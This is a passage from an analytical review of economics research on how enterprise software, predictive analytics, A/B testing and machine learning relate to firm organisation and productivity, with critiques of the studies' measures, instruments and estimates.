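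However, the ERP estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that standardised software suits centralised firms. Bloom and colleagues give the example of an exhaust factory whose filter supplier shuts down after a fire. With ERP, the plant manager can immediately see how many filters are in stock, which orders need them most urgently and which other suppliers sell them, and can reschedule production without asking headquarters. Because everyone records stocks and orders in the same standard system, the manager has the information to decide alone, much as Zara's templates enable its store managers to do. An intranet might have the opposite effect in the same firm by making it easy to ask headquarters what to do.

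### Hiring other firms' IT workers

Research on enterprise software covers what happens inside a firm. The claim that standardised firms are also the best sources of IT knowledge for other firms draws on separate research on knowledge spillovers. In *Job Hopping, Knowledge Spillovers, and Regional Returns to Information Technology Investments*, Tambe and Hitt (2010) developed the method that Wang and colleagues later extended to AI.

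Tambe and Hitt took their data from an online jobs board where about ten million people had posted or updated their career histories in 2007. Several hundred thousand of them were IT workers. According to the Brookings Institution, the records covered as much as a sixth of America's IT workforce over twenty years. The researchers matched employers to the accounts of public companies to see how many IT workers each company had in each year and where its new ones came from.

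A firm's IT intensity is the percentage of its workers who work in IT. A hiring firm's pool is the sum of the IT intensities of all the firms that each supplied at least 5% of its new IT workers. Suppose an insurer hires 100 IT workers, with 10 from a bank where 12% of employees work in IT, 6 from a retailer where 3% do, and the rest in ones and twos from other firms. The insurer's pool is 12 + 3 = 15. If the 10 had come from a software company with 60% of its employees in IT instead of from the bank, the pool would be 63.

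The pool then goes into an ordinary production function, with every variable in logarithms:

v = αₖk + αₗl + α꜀c + αₛs + controls,

where v is value added (output minus materials), k is capital, l is other labour, c is the firm's own IT and s is the pool. If αₛ is above zero, firms that hire from IT-intensive employers produce more than their own inputs would predict.

In a simple comparison of firms, αₛ was 0.025. It fell to 0.005 when Tambe and Hitt controlled for everything constant about each firm, so most of the simple association reflected lasting differences between firms. The lower estimate was still five standard errors from zero, and it implies that doubling the pool is associated with about 0.35% more value added. Tambe and Hitt calculate from it that the return to other firms' IT is about 20% of the return to a firm's own.

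The researchers also checked whether successful firms simply attract people from IT-intensive employers. A pool based on the moves of IT workers had a coefficient of 0.012, while one based on the moves of managers, salespeople and other staff had a coefficient of zero. Those other workers presumably like successful employers too, so reputation is an unlikely explanation. Being near IT-intensive firms helped only companies that hired from them. A second pool, built from the source firms' value added per employee, had no significant effect alongside the IT pool, so the gain did not come from hiring out of productive firms in general.

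In the journal article that followed in 2014, *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth*, Tambe and Hitt estimate that over two decades, spillovers through hiring contributed 20% to 30% as much to productivity growth as firms' own IT investments did.

*Are All Spillovers Created Equal?* (Wu, Jin and Hitt, 2018) examined whether the mix of firms a company hires from matters, using job histories to map hiring between firms separately for IT workers and everyone else. Hiring IT workers from a structurally diverse network, roughly one whose firms have few links with one another, substantially raised productivity. Hiring other workers from such a network brought little benefit. An earlier conference version (Wu, Jin and Hitt, 2014) suggested that this is because IT workers from unconnected firms bring ideas that do not overlap, whereas new organisational practices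 are hard to transfer unless a firm repeatedly hires people who have seen them at work.

### Where the claim about standardised sources came from

Wang and colleagues cite both studies for their view that IT knowledge spreads mainly from large, standardised firms. They also cite Tambe and Hitt for the point that these firms invest heavily in IT. Only the point about heavy investment matches what Tambe and Hitt tested, and the point about standardisation is a later inference.

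Tambe and Hitt's 2010 analysis has no variable for whether a source firm had standardised processes. Size does not directly affect the pool either, because IT intensity is a ratio. In the example above, the software company adds 60 to the insurer's pool whether it has 200 employees or 20,000, and whether or not it has written procedures. A national retailer that runs every shop on one ERP system adds 3. Wu, Jin and Hitt studied the pattern of links between firms, not how standardised those firms were.

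Tambe and Hitt's explanation also differs from the one Wang and colleagues give. Tambe and Hitt argue that firms need people to bring in IT-related methods from other firms, because each firm has to adapt the methods to its own circumstances. If manuals and vendors' courses were enough, a firm would gain less from hiring someone who had already used the methods. They also stress decentralised work when they review the practices that raise the return to IT.

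Brynjolfsson and colleagues also think that processes are easy to copy within a firm but hard to copy between firms. They attribute at least 80% of the cost of an enterprise software project to training and practices specific to the firm. In 2000 the retailer Kmart announced a $1.7 billion programme to adopt many of the processes used by Walmart, its more efficient rival. A year later Kmart wrote off $130 million of IT and distribution centres, and in January 2002 it declared bankruptcy.

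Wang and colleagues could still be right about a narrower kind of knowledge. Someone who has installed SAP's software at one company can probably install it at another, even if the first company's way of running its warehouses would not suit the second. A researcher could test whether standardised firms are better sources by splitting each firm's pool into IT workers from standardised employers and all other IT workers, then comparing the two coefficients.

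## Predictive analytics, 2005 to 2021

Predictive analytics uses past data to forecast something a firm cares about, such as next month's orders or which machine will break down next. It falls between conventional software and AI. Like a machine-learning model, it gives estimates that a firm has to check against what happens, but many of its methods are decades old, and a firm can do a good deal with ordinary regressions. If AI suits a different kind of firm because its output is a prediction rather than the result of a fixed rule, predictive analytics should suit that kind of firm too.

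### A compulsory survey of factories

For *The Power of Prediction* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions to a survey that manufacturers must answer by law. They asked how often each plant relied on predictive analytics, which they defined as statistical models that forecast things like demand, production or staffing. Respondents chose never, yearly, monthly, weekly or daily for 2015, and did the same from memory for 2010. The usable answers covered more than 30,000 plants.

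Among plants with complete data for both years, 73% used predictive analytics in 2010 and 80% in 2015, though most plants used it only yearly or monthly. The definition includes machine learning, but few American manufacturers used machine learning even in 2018, so the results mostly concern older statistical methods.

The researchers compared plants in the same narrow industry and year, controlling for labour, capital, materials and energy. Plants that used predictive analytics sold 2.9% more than those that did not, or $918,000 a year for a plant with typical sales of $32 million. When the researchers also controlled for IT capital, education, production design and management practices, the difference fell to 1.45%, or $464,000. Each step up in how often a plant used predictive analytics, such as from yearly to monthly, was associated with 0.9% higher productivity.

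Plants may have adopted analytics because they expected to gain from it, so the researchers used government rules that make plants collect data, for example on emissions or injuries, as an instrument for adoption. These rules affected about a quarter of the sample. A plant under such rules already has sensors and trained staff, so it can adopt forecasting more easily, and the rules are meant to protect health and safety, not to raise output. With this instrument, each step up the scale raised productivity by 5.1%, almost six times the simple estimate. Going from never to daily use would then raise productivity by more than 20%, which is hard to believe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that errors in the survey answers had pushed the simple estimate down, or that the plants most influenced by the rules also gained most.

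The rules may also have raised productivity without any forecasting. The estimates imply that plants with mandatory data collection were about 1.6% more productive than other plants and about a third of a step higher on the frequency scale. The instrument is valid only if the whole 1.6% came from that third of a step. But the researchers' own example, the aluminium company Alcoa, could have become more productive without a forecast. A new chief executive made safety the priority there in the late 1980s, and the company used the resulting data to create new performance measures, which it linked to managers' pay. The researchers controlled for several management practices, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

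The timing of the gains is better evidence. Plants that had adopted analytics by 2010 were more productive than non-adopters from the start of the data. Plants that adopted between 2010 and 2015 were no more productive than non-adopters until 2013, moved ahead in 2014, and had caught up with the early adopters by 2016. It is therefore unlikely that these later plants adopted analytics because they were already doing well. But new plant managers who introduced analytics along with other improvements could have produced the same pattern.

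### Where the gains appeared

Most plants seem to have gained little or nothing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested three possible complements, one at a time:

| Feature of the plant | Gain from analytics without it | Gain with it |
|---|---|---|
| IT capital in the top 10% | 0.8% (not significant) | 4.1% |
| Share of workers with a degree in the top 25% | 0.5% (not significant) | 2.9% |
| Production designed for high flow efficiency | 0.1% (not significant) | 3.1% |

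The interaction was significant at the 1% level for flow efficiency, at the 5% level for education and only at the 10% level for IT capital. The IT result may simply reflect a higher return to analytics in large plants. The researchers ranked plants by total IT capital, not IT capital per worker, so the top tenth probably consists mostly of large plants. They controlled for the number of workers but did not let the return to analytics vary with it.

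The researchers conclude that analytics produced gains only in plants with at least one of the three features. The table supports the claim that plants needed a feature better than the claim that any one feature was enough. For example, a job shop with many graduates counts as "with" in the second row but "without" in the third, where the average gain for plants "without" is close to zero. The results do not show whether having many graduates was enough for such a plant to gain from analytics.

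The adoption test also supported complementarity, but the differences were small. A plant with all three features was 5.4 percentage points more likely to use analytics than a plant with none. The researchers call this an increase of over 26% because they compare it with a baseline of 20.6% from their regression. Compared with the actual adoption rate of about 74%, the increase is about 7%.

The finding about flow efficiency is new, since earlier research had already linked computers to skilled workers. The researchers counted a plant as flow-efficient if it used continuous-flow production or cellular manufacturing, which groups together the machines needed for a family of similar parts. About 35% of plants qualified. The rest included batch manufacturers, development sites and job shops, which make small quantities of many products to order.

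A mill might make one grade of paper day and night, on a single line that presses and dries pulp into rolls. Sensors record speed, moisture and vibration every few seconds. Because the product hardly changes, engineers can compare today's readings with last year's and learn which vibrations tend to come before a bearing fails.

Suppose a bearing in a mill fails without warning four times a year, and each failure stops the line for ten hours at $20,000 an hour. That costs $800,000. A model that predicts three of the four failures lets staff replace the bearing in planned stops of two hours. If it also gives five false alarms, the mill has eight planned stops and one breakdown, which together cost $520,000. The model saves $280,000 a year.

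Suppose a job shop has as many failures as the mill but can move work to another machine when one stops, so each lost hour costs only $500. Its breakdowns cost $20,000 a year, and a model as accurate as the mill's would save $7,000. The shop's model would probably be less accurate, because the machines' vibrations change with every job. If it predicted one failure in four and gave ten false alarms, the shop would lose $6,000 by acting on it.

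Prediction pays in the mill because the past is a better guide to the future there and mistakes cost more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add in a June 2021 draft that job shops and development sites often emphasise novelty and experimentation, and that variation is part of their purpose. Fewer than 0.7% of plants a year switched to continuous flow, so probably few plants redesigned their production to suit their forecasts.

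This is evidence that predictive analytics suits standardised production, meaning few products made in large volumes by a fixed route. The researchers did not measure whether workers followed written procedures, and a plant with standardised production, such as a paper mill, can still leave many decisions to its operators. They also point out that measuring productivity at a single plant misses some benefits of innovation. A job shop that spends a month on a prototype will look unproductive even if another plant in the same company later profits greatly from it.

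### Forecasts at headquarters

Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian studied Census Bureau data on more than 25,000 plants. According to the Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, they found that companies using predictive analytics gave plant managers less authority, notably over staffing and marketing. Headquarters used to depend on plant managers' knowledge of local demand and staffing needs. Once it could forecast these from the plants' data, it had less reason to delegate.

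The same reasoning can explain both this result and the one for ERP, though they seem to be opposites, since ERP was associated with more autonomy for plant managers. ERP gave plant managers information they would otherwise have had to ask for, while analytics gave headquarters information that only the plant manager used to have. The finding links the move to headquarters with the adoption of analytics, so it does not show that centralised companies gained more from their forecasts.

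Plants may also standardise further once they have the forecasts. In *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, an earlier working paper from the same project, plants that increased their use of analytics between 2010 and 2015 narrowed their range of products, held less stock, shipped more and spent less on managers' pay. In their June 2021 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead associate analytics with a steady number of managers. Both results could hold if plants kept the same number of managers and paid them less, but neither shows how many layers of management the company had.

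### Inventors in scattered groups

The main evidence for decentralisation comes from research and development. *Data Analytics Supports Decentralized Innovation* (Wu, Lou and Hitt, 2019) studied 1,864 publicly traded firms from 1988 to 2013. It compared the value of analytics to firms whose inventors work in many separate groups with its value to firms whose inventors work in a few closely connected groups.

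A conference draft of *Data Analytics Supports Decentralized Innovation* measures analytics skills by counting the employees at each firm who could process data and find patterns in it. The researchers identified these employees from six million résumés for the years up to 2007 and 3.7 million job reviews for later years. To measure decentralisation, they linked inventors who had appeared on the same patent and used an algorithm to find clusters in each firm's network. They then calculated how dispersed the clusters were, using a version of the Herfindahl index applied to clusters of inventors instead of market shares. A firm whose 100 inventors form ten clusters of ten counts as much more decentralised than one whose 100 inventors form a single cluster.

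In their example, Google had many small, loosely connected groups, while most of Apple's inventions came from a few tight clusters. Wu told Knowledge at Wharton that small groups understand their own problems well but often do not know what others are doing. Analytics can search a lot of existing work and find a technique from another field that solves the problem. A centralised firm can use the same tools but gains less, because it already has ways of sharing knowledge.

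The results fit this account. Firms whose inventors were more scattered employed more people with analytics skills, even after the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms. In a firm one standard deviation more decentralised than average, each extra standard deviation of analytics skills was associated with 2.2% higher productivity. Neither decentralisation nor analytics skills had a significant effect on its own.

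The researchers also used instrumental variables, including the analytics skills at the firms each company hired from, and got similar estimates of 2.6% to 2.7%. But the research on job-hopping found that hiring from IT-intensive employers itself appears to raise productivity. New employees may bring other useful knowledge besides analytics skills, so this instrument does not reliably isolate the effect of analytics.

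The benefit also depended on the kind of invention. The draft distinguishes patents that create a wholly new technology, patents that combine existing technologies in a new way, and patents that reuse a known combination. Analytics and decentralisation together had no detectable effect on new technologies. For new combinations, having one standard deviation more analytics skills was associated with about 4% more patents in the more decentralised firms. That is four extra patents a year for a firm with 100 a year, or one extra patent every five years for a firm with five a year. The draft found no significant effect on reuse, but the published abstract says analytics helped decentralised firms with reuse as well, so the result for new combinations is more dependable.

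The measure of decentralisation is based on who invents with whom, so it doesn't capture who has the authority to decide. A research director could choose every project for twenty separate teams, and the firm would still count as decentralised. Wu and colleagues see an advantage in measuring how people actually work together instead of relying on the organisation chart. But an executive cannot use their result to decide whether to give teams control of their own budgets.

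It is also unclear how much of the productivity gain came from invention. The published abstract attributes the effect mainly to employees who were not inventors. In the draft, the estimates for inventors and other employees were almost identical, at about 1.8%, but only the estimate for other employees was statistically significant. These employees may have helped the inventors search. Alternatively, firms with scattered inventors may operate in many markets, where people with data skills are also useful for pricing and advertising. Firm size is a less likely explanation, because sales were only weakly correlated with the dispersion of inventors (0.09).

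### Production and invention

Some of the same researchers had already compared production with invention directly. Wu and Hitt, in *How Do Data Skills Affect Firm Productivity*, surveyed 331 large firms in 2008 and matched the answers to résumés and accounts from 1987 to 2007. They scored how much each firm emphasised process improvement, using questions about incremental improvements, operational excellence and performance metrics. They scored innovation separately, using questions about how fast the firm launched products and how early it adopted new technology.

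In process-oriented firms, data skills one standard deviation higher were associated with 3.3% higher productivity. The estimates for innovation-oriented firms were negative, though not always statistically significant. The innovation score was rough, with a reliability of only 0.48, and the researchers had to apply each firm's 2008 answers to the previous twenty years.

Wu and Hitt also repeated the analysis with general IT skills in place of data skills, so theirs is one of the few studies to cover an older and a newer technology in the same firms and years. IT skills had no significant interaction with process orientation. If the difference between IT skills and data skills is real, it counts against the claim about AI, because the newer technology did better in process-oriented firms. But the researchers estimated the two interactions in separate models, so the difference may be due to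 chance.

The results for factories and for inventors are compatible if the value of analytics depends on whether useful past data exist. The paper mill has years of comparable readings. Inventors have much more to search when they combine two known technologies, which patents and articles already describe, than when they create something wholly new. Wu, Hitt and Lou (2020), in *Data Analytics, Innovation, and Firm Productivity*, found that analytics was more valuable in firms that focused on improving processes and in firms that combined diverse existing technologies.

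The two uses call for different kinds of organisation because their data come from different places. In a factory, uniform production makes the readings comparable, so one model can stay useful for a long time. In research, useful knowledge is spread across many fields, and having every team work on the same things would not help anyone find it. A chemicals company could therefore use central forecasting in its continuous-flow plants while keeping its inventors in scattered groups. None of these studies tested that combination. Testing it would require measuring analytics and organisation separately in the plants and laboratories of the same companies, because a single company-wide score would average the plants and laboratories together.

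## Startups that test and prototype, 2008 to 2020

A startup with a new product has no past sales for a model to learn from, so it has to create data by showing customers something and seeing how they respond. The best-known way to do this is the lean startup method, which the entrepreneurs Steve Blank and Eric Ries popularised. Founders write down a guess about what customers want, build the simplest product that could prove the guess wrong, and watch how customers react. They then improve the product or change direction, and test the next guess. The method is named after lean manufacturing, which reduces waste in making a known product, but its purpose is to find out what to make.

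### Prototypes and controlled experiments

The method combines prototyping with controlled experiments. In prototyping, a firm shows customers an early version of a product to find out whether it is worth building. In a controlled experiment, or A/B test, a firm shows each of two versions of an existing product to a different, randomly chosen group of users and measures which does better.

The Chinese drinks company Genki Forest began with tea. It used AI to analyse social media posts and learned that young people worried about sugar. It then launched several low-sugar test products, and customers' reactions led it to switch from tea to sparkling water, which sold very well.

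*Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a guide to controlled experiments, describes a proposal to lengthen the titles of adverts on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Managers gave it a low priority, and it waited for more than six months until a developer saw how easy it was to code and tested it on randomly chosen users. It brought in more revenue than any earlier idea at Bing. Microsoft, a large firm, gained from the experiment because an employee could run it without waiting for managers to make the idea a priority.

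Testing a prototype on very few people can give a clear answer. If a fifth of customers would buy a new drink, the chance that twenty randomly chosen customers would all refuse it is about 1% (0.8²⁰). Twenty refusals are therefore good evidence that fewer than a fifth would buy it. But twenty customers are too few to show whether a green label sells 2% better than a blue one.

### How many users an A/B test needs

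Suppose 5% of visitors to an online shop buy something, and a new page would raise this to 5.1%. If the shop shows each page to 1,000 visitors, it can expect about 50 purchases from the old page and 51 from the new one. Chance alone typically makes the two counts differ by about 10, so the shop could not reliably detect the improvement with this test.

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a standard rule for the number of users each version needs:

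n ≈ 16σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across users and δ is the smallest difference the firm wants to detect. With this many users, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level. When the outcome is whether someone buys, σ² is p(1 − p), which here is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. To detect a rise of 0.1 percentage points, the shop needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.001² = 760,000 visitors for each page.

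| Rise in share who buy | Visitors needed for both pages | Time with 2,000 visitors a week | Time with 2 million visitors a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 7.5% | 2,432 | 9 days | 12 minutes |
| 5% to 6% | 15,200 | 8 weeks | 1.3 hours |
| 5% to 5.1% | 1,520,000 | 15 years | 5 days |

Most changes to a website have small effects. Kohavi and colleagues, several of whom have run tests at large companies, say the gains are typically under 1%. At Airbnb, 250 experiments on search results over a year and a half raised bookings by 6% in total, and the average successful one added 0.3%.

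Small tests can also mislead. One published experiment with 919 visits found that rounding the corners of buttons and other elements raised clicks by 55%. When Kohavi and colleagues repeated it on three websites with about two to three million users each, they got increases of 0.2% to 0.7%, none significant at the 5% level.

Controlled experiments favour firms with many users, which are often large firms. These firms also earn more from each gain. A 0.3% increase in sales is worth $3 million to a firm with $1 billion in sales and $3,000 to one with $1 million. A startup has to test bolder changes or rely on prototypes. Even if AI rewards experimentation, it may not reward small firms.

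### What A/B testing did for startups

Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2022) report in *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* that startups performed 30% to 100% better after a year of A/B testing. They did not study AI, but knowing what testing does by itself helps in judging whether AI makes it more valuable.

The working paper *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (2019) followed 35,918 technology startups founded between 2008 and 2013. One commercial database showed when startups installed an A/B testing tool on their websites, and another estimated their weekly page views from April 2015 to July 2018. About 17% of the startups used a testing tool at some point.

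The estimated benefit shrank as the researchers added controls:

| Controls | Coefficient on using an A/B tool | Implied difference in page views |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 2.802 | about 16 times as many |
| Also fixed differences between startups | 0.464 | 59% more |
| Also number of other web tools | 0.118 | 13% more |
| Also each startup's growth trend | 0.085 | 9% more |

(The coefficients are in logarithms. The working paper quotes them directly as percentages, which is close for small coefficients but not for large ones.)

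Nearly all of the raw gap therefore came from the kind of startup that installs testing tools. The last estimate is more persuasive. Startups showed no upward trend in the year before they adopted a tool, and the gain took about a year to appear. The same analysis of tools that supply fonts, which should do little for growth, showed no benefit. But a new product manager who changed several things at once could also explain the gain. The published estimate is also several times larger than the working paper's, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

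Koning and colleagues also counted product launches at 13,186 startups that had raised funding, using news headlines containing "launches" or "introduces". Startups launched 9% to 18% more products when they used A/B testing, perhaps because cheaper tests encouraged people to propose more ideas. A director at the meal-kit company Blue Apron said that one or two teams there used to run one or two tests a quarter, but that every product team now ran tests and at least ten were live at any time.

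Startups that tested had more failures and more large successes. Testing raised the chance that a startup had over 100,000 page views in a given week by 1.4 percentage points, and the chance that it had none by 0.7 points. The failures were mostly among younger startups. A testing tool raised the chance of a week without page views by an estimated 5 points for a two-year-old startup and less than 1 point for a six-year-old one. Koning and colleagues interpret this as young startups learning sooner that an idea will not work, which can save the founders years.

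The median startup in the sample had only about 1,600 page views a week at the start, enough to detect only a very large effect. Some young startups may have acted on noise. Duke University's summary of the research, *Scientific approach to testing ideas helps startups fail and scale faster* (2021), suggests that small startups without funding could benefit most from A/B testing. It adds that only 13% of these startups used A/B testing, compared with 25% of those with outside investors. The working paper gives little support for the idea that they could benefit most, since the estimated effect on page views was negative for the youngest startups, though not clearly different from zero.

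Koning and colleagues could not see which tests the startups ran or who decided what to do with the results. In *The Politics of Experimentation*, Hall and Hasan (2020) warn that the politics of decision-making inside a firm may limit the benefits of testing.

### AI and lean practice in China

Xiaoning Wang and Lynn Wu tested whether AI and lean practice complement each other in *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations*. They argue that AI learns from existing data, while lean practice creates new data, so each makes up for a weakness in the other. AI can also suggest more ideas than a team would think of, and prototyping and testing help the team choose among them.

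The researchers studied about 1,800 Chinese startups founded between 2011 and 2020. About 600 made software and 1,200 made physical products. To measure AI, they counted the job adverts, news reports and posts on the startup's WeChat account that contained terms such as "machine learning" or "neural network". They measured lean practice the same way, using terms such as "minimum viable product" and "A/B testing". They counted new products by copyright registrations for software startups and by trademarks for the others.

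In the adoption test, startups that scored higher on lean practice also scored higher on AI. In the performance test for software startups, the estimated change in the next year's copyrights from one extra standard deviation of AI was

−2.69 + 1.79 × L,

where L is the startup's lean score in standard deviations from the mean. The interaction of 1.79 is more than six standard errors from zero. For physical products it was 22.8 trademarks.

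Wang and Wu's formula implies that AI was associated with 2.7 fewer software copyrights in the average startup, 0.9 fewer in startups one standard deviation above the mean on lean practice, and 0.9 more in startups two standard deviations above. Few startups scored high enough for the association to be positive. Wang and Wu describe the result as 1.8 more copyrights at one standard deviation above the mean, but 1.8 is the difference between the estimate there and the estimate for the average startup. Yet when the model omits the interaction between AI and lean practice, AI is associated with one extra copyright a year.

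A few startups with extreme scores may explain the conflict, since the highest lean score is more than thirteen standard deviations above the mean. The researchers also used the logarithm of copyrights, which reduces the influence of startups with very many copyrights. The interaction was still positive and nearly four standard errors from zero, but the loss for the average software startup disappeared. So, at least in software, the evidence that AI and lean practice are complements is stronger than the evidence that AI does harm without lean practice.

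Startups choose whether to invest in AI, so the researchers used government policy as an instrument for that choice. They found 3,231 provincial policies that mentioned AI, many offering subsidies or tax relief, and counted how many were active in each startup's province each year. Their second instrument was news of AI adoption by other firms in the same industry. Their instrument for lean practice was the practices of companies in other industries and provinces that shared a board member with the startup.

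With these instruments, the estimated interaction for software tripled to 5.6. Wang and Wu sensibly rely on the direction of such estimates and not their size. They also checked that neither AI instrument predicted new products among startups that had not adopted AI, which suggests that the provinces were not helping every startup. But a province that subsidises AI gives startups a reason to describe more of their work as AI, which weakens the instrument because the researchers measured AI by what firms and journalists wrote. A shared board member may also pass on useful advice unrelated to testing.

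### Discovery and optimisation

Wang and Wu divide AI by purpose. Firms use discovery-oriented AI to find something they do not know, such as a group of customers nobody serves. They use optimisation-oriented AI to improve something when the goal is already clear. Airbnb, for example, used AI to classify photographs of rooms and A/B tests to find out which features of the images mattered.

They expected discovery-oriented AI to work best with prototyping and to help with first releases, because both help a firm find a market. They expected optimisation-oriented AI to work best with controlled experimentation and to help with later versions. They defined a first release as software registered as version 1.0 or a trademark covering a type of product that was new to the firm.

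The table shows the interaction for each pairing, measured in copyrights or trademarks a year. Asterisks mark estimates that are significant at the 5% level.

| AI and lean practice | Software, first releases | Software, later versions | Physical, first releases | Physical, later versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and prototyping | 0.44* | 0.07 | 1.43* | 0.16 |
| Optimisation and controlled experimentation | 0.16 | 0.54* | 0.55 | 2.51* |
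| Discovery and controlled experimentation | −0.47 | 0.08 | −1.07* | 0.35 |
| Optimisation and prototyping | −0.13 | −0.51 | −0.84 | −1.44 |

All four predicted positive effects appeared, and no other pairing had a significant positive effect. This suggests that rich startups didn't just have more of everything, because then the mismatched pairings should have had positive effects too. The four estimates are only 2.0 to 2.3 standard errors from zero, so none would be convincing alone, but the same pattern in software and physical products makes chance a less likely explanation.

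Development times fit the pattern too. First releases took about 175 days on average. For these, combining discovery-oriented AI with prototyping was associated with an extra saving, beyond the separate effects of each, of 25 days in software and 41 days in physical products. For later versions, the extra saving from combining optimisation-oriented AI with controlled experimentation was only 9 days in software and 7 days in physical products.

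The two successful pairings suit firms at different stages. A startup can combine discovery-oriented AI with prototypes before it has customers. Combining optimisation-oriented AI with controlled experiments requires a product with existing users, preferably many, so an established company may be better placed than a startup to profit from it.

### Lab technicians, missing failures and other software

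The keywords for lean practice are broad. The three for controlled experimentation are "experimentation", "lab (technician)" and "A/B testing". A startup that hired a technician to check the acidity of its drinks would count as experimenting on its product, even if it never compared two versions with customers. Those for prototyping include "verification" and "customer/market demand", which could appear in almost any advert for a sales job. By these keywords, 69% of the software startups had used controlled experimentation at some point, about four times the share of startups in Koning and colleagues' data that had ever installed an A/B testing tool.

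Wang and Wu compared their AI measure with AI patents and found that the two were correlated. They had no similarly direct check for lean practice. They showed that startups without state funding scored higher on it, which they expected because state funders usually want a fixed business plan. But these startups may differ from state-funded ones in many other ways.

Trademarks are also a loose measure of new products. The median physical-product startup had 34 employees and applied for 44 trademarks a year, but it probably did not launch that many products. The researchers got similar results when they used funding or online searches for the startup as the outcome, so the finding does not depend entirely on trademarks.

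Survivor bias could push Wang and Wu's results in either direction. They collected their data in 2020 and do not discuss whether startups that had already closed were missing. If startups that bought AI without testing their products tended to run out of money and close, the survivors would make AI without lean practice look better than it was, and the true interaction between AI and lean practice would be larger than estimated. But if combining AI with lean practice leads to more failures as well as more successes, as A/B testing did in Koning and colleagues' sample, leaving out the failures would exaggerate the benefit. Koning and colleagues' data are less exposed to this bias because startups that failed during the study stayed in the sample with zero page views.

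Neither study measured management layers or who had the right to make decisions. Wang and colleagues also consider lean startup practice in their study of spillovers, but at the firms that supply AI workers.

Wang and Wu also did not test any other kind of IT. Prototypes and A/B tests might raise the return to cloud computing or customer databases just as much, because those technologies also help a startup build and change products quickly. To help settle this, a researcher could count mentions of cloud or database software in the same job adverts, posts and news reports, estimate its interaction with lean practice in the same startups and years, and test whether the interaction for AI is larger.

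## Machine learning in American factories, 2012 to 2022

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that American manufacturers that used more AI were at first less productive than similar ones that used less. The losses fell mainly on older plants and firms, which have more established routines for AI to disturb than startups do and may depend on them. The data on AI use are for 2017 and 2021, before generative AI spread, so "AI" here means things like cameras that spot faulty parts and software that learns to predict machine failures, not models that write text or code.

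### Two surveys and an index of AI use

The main dataset comes from a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants in 2021. The average plant had about 170 employees and was 29 years old. A second dataset follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, records which AI technologies they used in 2017 and tracks their growth to 2021. It has less detail than the 2021 survey on how plants are organised.

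The 2021 survey defined AI as a system that can perceive and learn about its environment and then make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Managers said whether their plant relied on AI for each of six functions: production scheduling, quality control, safety and environmental compliance, maintenance, logistics and sales forecasting. They also said which AI technologies the plant used, such as machine vision, speech recognition and AI-enabled robots. The researchers put the answers on a common scale, added them up and rescaled the total so that one unit equals one standard deviation.

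The index mostly measures how many uses a plant has found for AI, not how well the AI works. A plant that was only testing or piloting a technology scored zero for it, so the index leaves out the stage when plants experiment most.

The survey asked separately about predictive analytics, such as a regression that forecasts next month's orders, and AI, such as a system that keeps learning from pictures of finished parts. About 65% of American plants used some predictive analytics, but only 23% used any AI. Plants one standard deviation higher on predictive analytics were 0.39 standard deviations higher on AI, so the two overlap but are far from identical.

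### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a major technology might lower productivity at first because firms have to invest in things like training and new processes before it pays off, and because national statistics mostly fail to count these investments.

Suppose a factory's 100 workers produce $10 million a year. For one year, ten of them stop making goods to prepare data and redesign the schedule, and output falls to $9 million. Official productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten workers have created something of lasting value. Later, all 100 workers use the new schedule and produce $10.5 million. Official productivity now looks too high, because the statistics don't count the schedule as an input. A graph of the error over time dips and then rises, like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that, after correcting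 for such investments in computer hardware and software, American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than the official measure by the end of 2017.

The dip may be smaller in other countries. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. If investors value a dollar of software at more than a dollar, the researchers treat the excess as uncounted investment. They estimate that software investment made American productivity growth appear as much as 1.4 percentage points too low, and that the error was much smaller in France, Germany, Britain and Japan. They suggest that firms in those four countries spent less on reorganising. They had to estimate most of each firm's software from its industry's average, so the country comparison is rough.

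McElheran and colleagues argue that factories suffer a real loss as well as a measurement error. They give the example of an algorithm that tries new settings on a production line. Suppose the line normally makes 1,000 good parts an hour but averages 900 while the algorithm tests fifty settings for an hour each. The plant loses 5,000 parts. If the best setting makes 1,020 an hour, the plant recovers the loss after 250 hours. If the plant switches to another product after 200 hours, it recovers only 4,000 of those parts.

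### A loss of 1.3% or 44%

Plants that use more AI look more productive mainly because they are larger. With controls only for other kinds of analytics, a plant one standard deviation higher on the AI index had about 10% more value added. The difference almost vanished when the researchers controlled for size and industry. When they also controlled for management practices, education, age and the value of the plant's equipment, total factor productivity was 1.33% lower in the plant with more AI, an estimate about two standard errors from zero. Controlling for equipment matters because AI users own more of it, and it raises output by itself.

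A different method, applied to the second dataset, produced a similar result. The researchers assumed that almost no firms used AI in 2012 and compared changes within firms from then until 2017. Firms whose AI use was one standard deviation higher lost 1.9% in productivity relative to other firms, and their sales fell by 2.6%. Lasting differences between firms cannot explain this result, but a change of management could.

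The loss of 44% comes from an instrument. The 2021 survey asked managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, and 12% mentioned a lack of AI expertise. The researchers used the absence of this answer as their instrument for AI use. Plants whose managers did not report the problem were 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their value added was 6.2% lower, with controls for size and other features. The instrumental estimate divides the second difference, in logarithms, by the first:

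−0.064 / 0.083 ≈ −0.77.

The estimated loss of labour productivity is 54% for each standard deviation increase in AI. With a control for equipment, the estimate becomes −0.587, a 44% loss of total factor productivity. The 95% confidence interval for this loss runs from about 13% to 65%.

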